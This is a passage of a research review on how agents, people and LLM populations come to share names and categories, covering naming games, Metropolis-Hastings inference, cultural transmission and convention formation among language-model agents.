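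In *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues found a similar pattern with objects in photographs. Agents trained only on success picked the right object 95% of the time, but their words matched English poorly, with a distance of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest match, a distance of 0.55, came from agents that succeeded only 72% of the time. Their training objective gave accurate reconstruction a weight of 0.98, simplicity 0.015 and success 0.005. The researchers found these weights by training 270 pairs of agents with different combinations and comparing the results with English. The study shows that this mixture of pressures can lead to fairly human-like words, but not that agents would arrive at the mixture by themselves.

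Rewarding communicative success can move agents away from categories they already share with people. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, first taught networks English colour terms from about 12,400 human descriptions. They then rewarded a speaker and a listener for picking the right colour out of three. Success rose from 87% to 94%, but the average distance between the agents' typical colour for a word and the human one grew from 10 to 40 units in CIE L\*a\*b\*. The distance grew only to 27 when the researchers repeated rare colour terms in the first stage so that agents saw each at least 200 times.

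The categories also became more ragged. The researchers drew the smallest region without dents or holes around all the colours an agent gave one name, and measured how much of it the category filled. This share fell from 60% to 24%, compared with 32% for people. Having the speaker play with 30 listeners in turn instead of one made the categories more compact, with a share of 31%, but also moved them even further from the human ones, to a distance of 49.

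## Can categories become shared without a reward for success?

Two agents that see the same objects from different angles can come to use the same names for them, and sort them in much the same way, without finding out whether they were understood. Steels and Belpaeme's genetic simulation had already produced shared categories without communication, but its agents inherited them. In the *Metropolis–Hastings naming game*, agents communicate but get no reward for success.

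### Accepting a name on one's own evidence

Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, generalised this game from earlier models. They left out feedback because children rarely get it when they learn words. Instead, they assumed joint attention, which infants are capable of early on. A game has four steps:

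1. Both agents look at the same object, each from its own angle, and form an internal representation of it.
2. The speaker picks a name at random, favouring names that fit its own representation.
3. The listener accepts the name or keeps the one it already uses for the object. The speaker doesn't find out which.
4. After a round of all the objects, the listener re-estimates its categories from the objects that now carry each name. The agents then swap roles.

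The listener accepts the name with probability

$$r=\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(z^{Li}\mid w^{Sp})}{P(z^{Li}\mid w^{Li})}\right)$$

where $z^{Li}$ is the listener's representation of the object, $w^{Sp}$ is the speaker's name for it and $w^{Li}$ is the listener's current name. The listener always accepts a name that fits better than its own, and sometimes accepts one that fits worse.

Suppose A and B look at a fruit that could be a "bado" or a "kimu", and both words are equally common.

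| | "bado" | "kimu" |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with what A perceives | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Fit with what B perceives | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Product of the two | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Probability given both | 60% | 40% |

A's evidence favours "bado" by three to one, so A proposes it 75% of the time. If B currently says "kimu", it accepts "bado" with probability 0.2/0.4, or 50%, so it switches in 37.5% of exchanges. If B says "bado", A proposes "kimu" 25% of the time and B always accepts. The switches in the two directions balance when B says "bado" 60% of the time, which is the probability that the combined evidence supports. If B accepted every name, it would say "bado" 75% of the time and ignore its own observations.

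This works for any numbers. An observer who could see both representations would give a word the probability

$$P(w\mid z^A,z^B)\ \propto\ P(w)\,P(z^A\mid w)\,P(z^B\mid w)$$

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method, draws samples from such a distribution by proposing changes and accepting each with a probability that corrects for how often it is proposed. The speaker proposes words in proportion to $P(w)\,P(z^A\mid w)$, so these factors cancel out of the acceptance probability. Only the listener's own two numbers remain, so the listener doesn't need access to the speaker's internal state.

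Taniguchi and colleagues proved that the whole game, including the learning, is a sampler of this kind. In the long run, the agents arrive at each combination of words and categories as often as a single learner with both agents' observations would, and in this sense they perform joint Bayesian inference. Agents built from neural networks only approximate this inference because they can't sample their internal representations exactly.

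The proof doesn't guarantee that the agents agree. With the categories in the example, A and B would each say "bado" 60% of the time but choose independently, so they would use the same word only 52% of the time. Agreement is high only if most objects clearly fit one word, and whether they do depends on what the agents learn.

### How well does it work?

Taniguchi and colleagues tested pairs of agents on 10,000 handwritten digits and on 2,350 pictures of ten kinds of fruit and vegetables. One agent saw the originals and the other saw rotated copies. Each agent used a neural network to compress each picture into a short list of numbers, treated as a point in space. It modelled each of ten words as a cloud of these points.

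The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's *kappa*,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of objects that both agents give the same name and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 55% of objects when chance would give 10%, kappa is 0.5. A second measure, the *adjusted Rand index*, compares an agent's groups with the true kinds, whatever the agent calls them. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random groups. The table gives averages over ten runs, with the index for each agent separately.

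| Condition | Digits: kappa | Digits: match with true kinds | Fruit: kappa | Fruit: match with true kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game | 0.91 | 0.78 and 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.76 and 0.77 |
| Every name accepted | 0.81 | 0.68 and 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.52 and 0.50 |
| No communication | 0.04 | 0.65 and 0.68 | −0.08 | 0.64 and 0.65 |
| One program sees both representations | – | 0.81 | – | 0.74 |

The jump in kappa from about 0 to 0.9 exaggerates how much talking improved the categories. Agents that never talk choose their names arbitrarily, so kappa would be near zero even if their categories were identical. The other, fairer measure shows that agents that never talked had already found much of the structure in the pictures, and that the naming game improved their categories moderately. The designers also gave the agents exactly ten words for ten kinds of things.

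When agents accepted every name they heard, their fruit categories were worse than with no communication, because they copied each other's mistakes too. Toquebiau and colleagues' imitation objective similarly makes a listener copy every name it hears, but their listeners also learned from identifying the target.

Agents can therefore come to share categories without a reward for success, but they need another source of information in its place. The listener always knows which object the speaker means, as if the speaker had pointed to it. It also checks whether the name fits what it sees, much as hearers in the ball-watching robot experiment checked whether a description was true. Vogt and Smith's agents got no feedback and could not be sure which object the speaker meant, and their categories differed much more from agent to agent than those of agents in a guessing game.

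### Collective predictive coding

*Predictive coding* is an influential theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and revises its internal model when a prediction is wrong. Taniguchi and colleagues proposed that societies do something similar. In their *collective predictive coding* hypothesis, people jointly infer a language that helps each of them predict what they perceive. *Atom as an Agent* (2026) gives the example of people looking at one apple from different sides. The word "apple" helps each of them predict their own view and links it to the others' views.

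In *Beyond Individuals*, Taniguchi (2025) extends the idea to memory and attention. His view, which he calls hypothetical, is that language is a representation the group builds outside any individual mind.

The hypothesis needs a reason why separate minds should have a common variable to infer. *From joint attention to shared symbols* derives one from the fact that both agents are looking at the same thing. If $z_A$ and $z_B$ are their internal states, the link between them is

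$$V(z_A,z_B)=\log\frac{p(z_A,z_B)}{p(z_A)\,p(z_B)}$$

Suppose apples and lemons are equally common, and each agent recognises them correctly 90% of the time. Both agents are then in the "apple" state in 41% of cases (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01). If they were looking at unrelated objects, this would happen in 25% of cases, so *V* is log(0.41/0.25), or about 0.49. For A in the "apple" state and B in the "lemon" state, the figures are 9% and 25%, and *V* is about −1.02. The kind of fruit completely explains the link between the agents' states, so it is a natural candidate for the meaning of a shared word.

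This derivation assumes that the world is divided into a limited number of categories and that the agents already attend to the same object. It fits fruit better than the random colour chips Steels and Belpaeme used, which had no natural kinds. Joint attention also doesn't determine which aspect of an object a word refers to, which is the problem Quine raised with "gavagai".

The evidence is weaker for groups than for pairs. *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (Inukai, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023) extended the game to several agents, which also came to share symbols, but this version only approximates joint inference. In the simulations of *From joint attention to shared symbols*, groups of up to 16 agents formed better categories when they talked. However, all the agents started with names taken from one agent's grouping of the objects, so the simulations don't show how a group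 would arrive at common names from scratch.

The largest gap is between such simulations and human societies. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) presents it as an open question whether real language use can carry out this kind of inference. *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game* (2023) tests the game with human players. But even if people accept names roughly as the formula predicts, it wouldn't follow that a whole society infers its language this way. Evidence that words help people predict things wouldn't be enough to show this either, because theories in which languages compress information efficiently predict the same.

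### Agents with different bodies

The same emotion may feel different in different bodies, whereas objects look similar to different observers. In a May 2026 study, *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding*, two agents named emotions. Agent A received the facial movements and voices of 12 male actors, and agent B received those of 12 female actors. Both groups of actors performed eight emotions, such as anger and calm. Each agent also had simulated bodily signals for how pleasant and arousing its state was.

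The researchers kept A's signals the same and varied B's. In one condition, B's body responded to happiness as if it were unpleasant. In two others, its signals for pleasantness or arousal were a quarter as strong. The table shows the average kappa over ten runs.

| Agent B's bodily signals | No communication | Every name accepted | Naming game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A's | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
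| Happiness feels unpleasant | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Weak signal for pleasantness | −0.01 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Weak signal for arousal | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| None for either agent | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Two agents whose bodily signals were reversed relative to each other agreed almost as well as matched agents, but agreement was lower when one agent's signals were weak. An agent can adapt to a reversal, as it can to the fixed sensor errors in Botoko Ekila and colleagues' study. Here, it learns that its own unpleasant state goes with the word its partner uses for happiness. A weak signal, however, makes the emotions themselves harder to tell apart.

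Being able to reject names mattered far more when agents had bodily signals. With only faces and voices, accepting every name worked nearly as well as the naming game (0.34 against 0.38).

Communication helped the less sensitive agent most. Agent B, whose arousal signal was weak, recognised 31% of angry performances without communication and 53% with it. Agent A recognised six of the eight emotions less well than it did with a matched partner, but its categories overall were still slightly better than when it learned alone.

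These results probably make emotions look easier to share than they are. The researchers generated the bodily signals from the emotion labels, giving each emotion its own typical level of pleasantness and arousal, so the agents could infer a good deal about the right answer from the signals. Real heartbeats and stomach feelings are unlikely to match emotions so closely. The actors' expressions were also posed.

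### Labels without conversation

Hearing the same words can make people's categories more alike even if they never talk to each other. In *Verbal labels promote representational alignment in the absence of communication*, Suffill and Lupyan reported this for people who sorted unfamiliar shapes. Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024) give a fuller account, with two experiments, in *Mind Melds*.

In the first experiment, 129 students arranged 20 irregular shapes of two visibly different kinds on a screen by similarity. Two groups had first done an easy matching task with such shapes. One heard "a talp" or "a gek" with each shape, depending on its kind, and the other heard white noise. The third group started arranging straight away.

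The researchers compared each pair of people in a group by correlating the distances they had left between the shapes, much as one calculates a representational similarity score. The average correlation was 0.20 for people who had heard the labels, 0.12 for those who had heard noise and 0.11 for those who had only sorted. In the second experiment, 122 people sorted patterns of dots based on a circle or a square, and the averages were 0.35, 0.27 and 0.21, in the same order.

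The labels seem to have worked by making the two kinds more distinct. People who had heard them tended to put shapes of the same kind closer together relative to shapes of different kinds. This explained the entire effect of the labels in the first experiment and most of it in the second. Still, an average of 0.20 means that two people's arrangements had little in common. Suffill and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which labels made people sort pictures of mountains more similarly only if they were trying to coordinate their categories.

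Neural networks show a similar effect. For *The role of shared labels and shared experiences in representational alignment* (2024), Mukherjee, Suresh and colleagues trained networks on pictures of spheres, cubes, cylinders and capsules. Some learned to name the shape, some to match identical pictures, and some to do both. The researchers then measured how closely the representations of two networks could be aligned, with higher scores meaning more alike. The average score was 3.05 for naming, 2.58 for both tasks and 1.67 for matching.

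They also varied how many training pictures two networks shared, from none to all. Networks that shared more pictures were more alike, but the overlap mattered much less for networks that had learned names, so learning the same names can apparently make up for some differences in experience.

In all these studies, the experimenters decided which things had the same name and taught everyone the same labels. The results therefore help to explain how people who learn an existing vocabulary come to share its categories, but not how a group without a vocabulary settles on one.

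### What new learners add

Communicative success may do surprisingly little to align people's categories when they have to create the vocabulary themselves. In *Communication Leads to the Emergence of Sub-optimal Category Structures*, Silvey, Kirby and Smith (2013) showed students 25 angular shapes that changed gradually into one another. Twenty people sorted them alone, giving similar shapes the same invented word. Another 22 played a communication game in pairs, and the analysis included ten of the 11 pairs.

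In each of the 100 rounds, the sender chose a word for one of the 25 shapes and the receiver guessed which shape it was. The pair earned 15 points for the right shape and fewer the further the guess was from it. Both players then saw the target and the receiver's choice, a kind of feedback that the naming game leaves out.

The pairs improved over time and did better than chance, but partners' categories were not significantly more alike than those of people who sorted alone. Pairs that scored higher didn't have significantly more similar categories either. The players used about ten words on average, compared with six for people sorting alone, and some of their words covered shapes that had little in common. Silvey and colleagues suggest that players remembered a few striking shapes and some early lucky guesses, and built their vocabulary around them.

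Ten pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and one of the two measures gave weak evidence that partners were more alike than people from different pairs. The comparison with people who sorted alone also isn't quite fair, because they took about 15 minutes and saw all the shapes and their labels at once, while the pairs had to remember their words for up to an hour. Talking can align human categories in other settings. Suffill and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had talked while building LEGO models together later sorted the pieces more consistently than people who had built without talking.

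In *The communicative emergence and cultural evolution of word meanings*, Silvey (2014) ran further experiments with people and added *cultural transmission*, in which new learners acquire a language from limited examples and pass it on. Pairs that only communicated ended up with poorly aligned meanings, as before. When the languages were also passed to new learners, meanings became more orderly over the generations, and partners' meanings became more alike.

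Learning from limited examples favours orderly categories. Suppose a word covers all hues from 0.1 to 0.4. A learner who has heard it for 0.15 and 0.35 will probably guess that it also covers 0.25. If the word covers three scattered hues, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a learner who has heard it only for 0.1 and 0.9 has no reason to use it for 0.5, so the category is likely to change or disappear. Two learners who fill the gaps in the same way will also end up with similar categories.

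Silvey concludes that transmission makes a system of words easier to learn, and that communication then leads people to share that system. In her account, communicative success therefore helps, but it helps more when other learners have already learned the words and passed them on.

Carlsson and colleagues separated the two processes in simulated networks that named colours. Their full model repeats three phases:

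1. A new speaker learns from up to 300 examples of how the previous speaker named colours. A new listener then learns to understand this speaker.
2. The two play a communication game and both learn from the reward.
3. The speaker names another 300 randomly drawn colours, which become the examples for the next generation.

The first generation learned from random names. The researchers ran the model 100 times for each of nine vocabulary sizes and then repeated the test with only transmission or only communication.

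| What the networks did | Resulting colour names |
|---|---|
| Transmission only | Often simpler than human ones; about 6% of runs ended with one word for all colours |
| Communication only | Often more complex than human ones |
| Both | As complex as human ones, and more like them than random efficient systems |

Transmission without a reward can thus lead to perfect agreement on a useless vocabulary, because a single word for everything is the easiest vocabulary to learn. The reward counteracts this by favouring words that distinguish colours.

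In another test, the researchers started the full model with colour names that were efficient but unlike those of any language in the World Color Survey. After many generations, the names' average distance from the closest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, on a scale where 0 means identical.

Carlsson and colleagues did not measure whether agents agreed with each other, and each generation had only one speaker. Their results are more informative about whether separate populations converge. The runs with three colour words each started from different random names but ended in two clusters. The larger cluster resembled human languages with three colour terms, and the smaller one resembled the theoretically most efficient system, which no language in the survey uses.

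## Do agents built on language models form shared categories by interacting?

Language models that have never exchanged a word already agree on a great deal. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name a member of a category, such as an occupation. In 14 categories with full human data, the models' top answer took 75% of their votes, while people's top answer took 34% of theirs. (The people were American undergraduates from around 2004, and a broader group would probably have varied more.)

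The agents in the earlier experiments began without words, and playing changed their categories or the weights of their networks. A language model has already learned its words and concepts from text, much of which other models were also trained on. Its weights usually stay fixed while it plays, and *From Signals to Structure* (2026) calls such agents "frozen". A frozen agent adapts only through its *context window*, the text it reads before each answer, which can include a record of past games. Deleting that record erases whatever the agent learned from its partners.

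Agreement that agents inherit from a shared model can look like a convention they formed by interacting. In one game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro always used "light on" to mean "cat". The choice was arbitrary, but every copy of the model made it, so Gemini coordinated well with itself and poorly with other agents.

### Agreeing on a letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of language-model agents play a version of the naming game. In each game, two randomly chosen agents picked a letter from the same list at the same time. Each agent's prompt described a partnership game in which the agent was advising Player 1. Both players gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't, and each was supposed to maximise its own total. The prompt also listed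 the agent's last five games, with both players' choices and the points. It didn't mention a group or offer any reward for agreement beyond the pair, and the researchers shuffled the letters every time.

The main experiments used 24 agents and ten letters, with every agent in a group running the same model. With each of the four models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the group settled on one letter. This took longer with Llama 2 than with the other three, which reached consensus by round 15, where the length of a round scales with group size. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached consensus, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

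*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found two other models in which no convention formed. The models that did converge did so 2 to 28 times faster than the classical naming game.

All letters were worth the same points, but groups chose some far more often than others. Sometimes this reflected a preference each agent already had. With the whole alphabet available, groups always chose "A", which single agents also strongly preferred. But groups also favoured certain letters when single agents had no measurable preference.

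Ashery and colleagues traced this to the way agents read their records. With only Q and M to choose from, a Llama 3.1 agent with no record picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After one game, agents almost always kept a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch, so the split stayed even. The preference appeared in the third game, most clearly after two mismatches:

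| First game | Second game | Chance of M next | Chance of Q next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | 85% | 15% |
| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | 55% | 45% |

The two records are mirror images, so an agent that treated the letters alike would choose Q in the second case as often as M in the first. Across the eight most likely records, the average chance of choosing M was 56.3%, and the two mirror-image records account for almost four fifths of the excess over 50%. This small lead grew in later games because agents met M more and more often in successful games. A version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions, also developed a collective bias, so instruction tuning can't be the only cause.

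The researchers then tested how firmly a group held to its letter by adding agents that always played the other one. The share needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% (one agent among 48, with Llama 3) to 67% (with Llama 2). Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, two models switched at 20%, five needed 30% or more, and two did not switch at any share tested.

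None of this shows that the agents shared a category. In the classical naming game, a name stands for an object, but these letters stand for nothing. The agents have nothing to sort, so they have no boundary between categories to agree on. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) adds that the study was not designed to show where the models' norms come from.

### Agreeing without a reward

Language models can also settle on a name without being told whether they have succeeded. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), agents running GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5 named one thing with meaningless labels and received no reward. The listener added the label it had just heard to its record, and the speaker's record did not change.

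In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of game to test which model prevails in a mixed group. The group had 24 agents, eight each from a large, a medium and a small model of one family. They filled each agent's 20-item record with a random string assigned to its model, such as "fmhja", so the three models started with different labels. The prompt described players repeatedly choosing a label for the same thing, and mentioned neither a reward nor a goal of agreeing.

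In all seven families, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Gemini, the strongest model's label won most often over 108 trials. When the researchers mixed three models of similar size from different families, the models' labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, which is not clearly different from chance.

Their explanation is that stronger models exaggerate the majority in their record. If 12 of the 20 labels in it are "fmhja", a model with no such tendency says "fmhja" 60% of the time, while a model with a strong one says it more often. Minegishi and colleagues describe the spread of label *k* by

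$$\frac{dx_k}{d\tau}=x_k\left(w_kx_k-\sum_l w_lx_l^2\right)$$

where $x_k$ is the label's share of what the group says, $w_k$ is the strength of the model that brought it, and one unit of τ is the time it takes to replace an agent's whole record. For three Gemma 4 models, the strengths were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If each label starts with a third of the total, the large model's label initially grows at a rate of 13% per unit of time and the medium model's at 5%, while the small model's shrinks at 18%. The large model's label won 78% of these trials. This supports the explanation only in part, because the researchers estimated the strengths from the same trials.

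These groups reached agreement by interacting, since the labels were random and every group started out divided. But the agents had no feedback on success to learn from. Their training had given them a tendency to follow the majority, and this produced agreement, as scores and lateral inhibition did in Steels's robots. They also had only one thing to name, as in the classical game.

### Inventing words for several things

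Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models*, gave agents three to ten pictures of invented creatures, rocks and artefacts. In each game, two agents looked at the same picture and succeeded if they produced the same made-up word for it. Two agents with three pictures needed 16 games on average to reach 95% consensus, and twenty agents with ten pictures needed 4,572. Each agent therefore played about 5 games per picture in the small group and 46 in the large one.

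These words do refer to something, but each picture was a single fixed item, and all agents processed it with the same frozen image network, CLIP. The agents never had to decide whether an old name applied to a new creature, so the experiment shows that they agreed on labels for items the designers had already separated.

*Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing categories. Its 27 stimuli combined three shapes, three colours and three amounts. Players first learned random words, such as "watopo", for 15 of the stimuli, then took turns describing a target that their partner had to pick out from among three distractors. The study compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of Llama 3 agents, and 15 pairs of one person and one agent.

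The model received each stimulus as text, for instance shape 1, colour green, amount 3, along with its current vocabulary. A marker in the prompt showed whether the last game with each stimulus had succeeded, and the instructions said that communicative success was important. When an agent produced a new word for a stimulus, that word replaced the old one.

Human pairs improved from 52% to 80% success over four rounds. Model pairs communicated reliably from the first round but did not improve. Mixed pairs had the lowest final success rate, 66%, although their languages resembled those of human pairs more than those of model pairs.

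When players labelled all 27 stimuli at the end, 62% of the model pairs' labels were distinct (about 17 words), compared with 84% for human pairs (about 23). The model pairs used some words for several stimuli and relied on context to show which one they meant. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the instruction to communicate was too weak to keep the words distinct, or that the distractors rarely required precise words.

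A word used for several stimuli could mark a category, but the researchers did not report whether both partners used it for the same stimuli. The prompt also gave the agents the distinctions of shape, colour and amount before the first game, so they only had to find words for them.

In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents had to handle an emergency together, with different information and a limit on messages. Some models built languages with their own grammar. New agents could learn these languages, and so could some models too weak to create one. This is good evidence that models can develop and pass on new ways of speaking, though these languages may still express concepts the models already had.

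### Passing colour categories from model to model

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, did measure categories. They first asked 39 models to name the 330 chips of the World Color Survey using 14 English colour terms. Only a few models came close to English speakers' categories, with Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model among the closest. Training on a great deal of English text evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will categorise colours as English speakers do.

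The researchers then took four of the better models and had each pass an invented colour vocabulary down a chain:

1. The chain starts with a random assignment of made-up words to the 330 chips, using 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 14 words.
2. The model sees a sample of chips with their words. Each chip appears only as three numbers called "features", and the prompt never mentions colour.
3. The model names all 330 chips.
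4. A sample of its answers becomes the examples for the next generation, which is the same model with a fresh context.

After about four generations, the initially random vocabularies were close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and accuracy and had become more like human languages. Gemini's vocabularies covered the whole range of complexity found in human languages. The other three models ended up with simple systems, much as Carlsson and colleagues' networks often did when they only passed names on.

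Two baselines suggest that Gemini's result is more than a by-product of grouping similar numbers. Its vocabularies were more efficient and more human-like than those of a standard clustering method. They also scored worse on both measures when the researchers shifted the words around the hue circle, as Kay and Regier had done with real languages. The shifting test was less conclusive for the other models.

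Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models aren't just imitating their training data. The invented words support this, but a model might recognise the numbers as colours because it has seen many such triples online. In the English test, the models named colours much worse when the researchers gave them CIE L\*a\*b\* coordinates instead. Gemini also struggled with circles that varied in size and in the angle of a spoke when they were given as numbers. It formed compact categories when it saw pictures instead, although the researchers show only four such chains.

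The chains contain no communication game, so no model has to understand another. Imel and Zaslavsky leave adding this pressure to future work. Each chain also consists of one model learning from itself. If learners follow Bayes' rule and share the same prior assumptions, such a chain is known to eventually reflect those assumptions, whatever it started from. Real models may not meet these conditions exactly, but two Gemini chains could arrive at similar categories without any contact, so the experiment is best read as measuring what a model brings to a conversation.

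### Does talking add anything?

To tell whether a conversation produced agreement, we need to know how much the agents would have agreed without it. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, using 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents and 42 pairs of people. One partner described one of 20 tangram pieces, abstract shapes with no standard names, and the other had to find it.

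The researchers also made "pseudo-pairs" from the transcripts by matching a round from one pair with a round from another in which the players discussed the same shape at about the same stage. Both speakers had therefore described that shape before, but not to each other.

| | GPT-5 agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Average length of a turn | About 59 tokens | About 7 tokens |
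| Wording in common, real pairs against pseudo-pairs | 0.979 against 0.982 | Odds about 7 times higher in real pairs |

The third row covers turns that contain wording both speakers used. Human partners developed short names, such as "the batman", that other pairs didn't use. The agents gave long geometric descriptions from the start and shared as much wording with members of other pairs as with their partners.

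This measure can't rule out a small effect of interaction. Two 59-token descriptions of the same shape will almost always share some words, so the score had no room to rise. A count of repeated wording was modestly higher in real pairs than in pseudo-pairs. The agents also had less opportunity to adapt, because a session ended as soon as one of them leaked a hidden tag, and they weren't rewarded for brevity. Still, if Wang and colleagues had not checked the pseudo-pairs, a 95% success rate with near-total overlap would have looked like a shared convention.

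Studies of freer conversation have found different results on whether meaning converges along with wording. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) reports that both converged when different models labelled texts together. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that wording became more repetitive over the turns, while similarity in meaning stayed flat or fell. Both papers compare what agents write, which may not show how the agents would sort new objects.

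Outside the laboratory, agents may also seek out others who already talk as they do. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) followed communities of AI agents for 18 weeks. Posts became more alike in specialised, mid-sized communities but not in large general ones. The study attributes this to agents sorting themselves into communities rather than adapting to them.

### Separating inherited from negotiated agreement

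None of these experiments with language models measures whether two agents' categories become more alike because they interacted. Kouwenhoven and colleagues had agents label stimuli before and after the game, but used the labels to study the structure of the language. Imel and Zaslavsky tracked categories without a game. Vera did compare internal representations with and without feedback, but those agents were simple learners built on an image network.

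A suitable experiment would start with agents that disagree. Copies of one model given the same prompt have little disagreement to resolve, so each agent should learn an invented word from different examples, and some pairs should combine different model families. Each agent would then sort unfamiliar items alone, before and after playing the communication game. It would judge the items one at a time so that it couldn't merely compare them with each other.

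The control pairs would see the same items and read equally long messages, but from agents in other pairs. If *d* is the share of items that two agents sort differently, the effect of interaction is

$$E=(d_{before}-d_{after})_{partners}-(d_{before}-d_{after})_{control}$$

Suppose disagreement falls from 30% to 10% between partners and from 30% to 22% in the control pairs. Partners have then converged by 20 percentage points, but only 12 of those points come from their interaction. The other 8 might arise because both agents drift back towards the categories they learned in training, which would make them more alike even if neither adapted to the other.

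Another condition could let the agents talk without telling them whether each game succeeded. Minegishi and colleagues' agents agreed on labels without that information, so if agents converge when they do get feedback, that alone wouldn't show that the feedback mattered.
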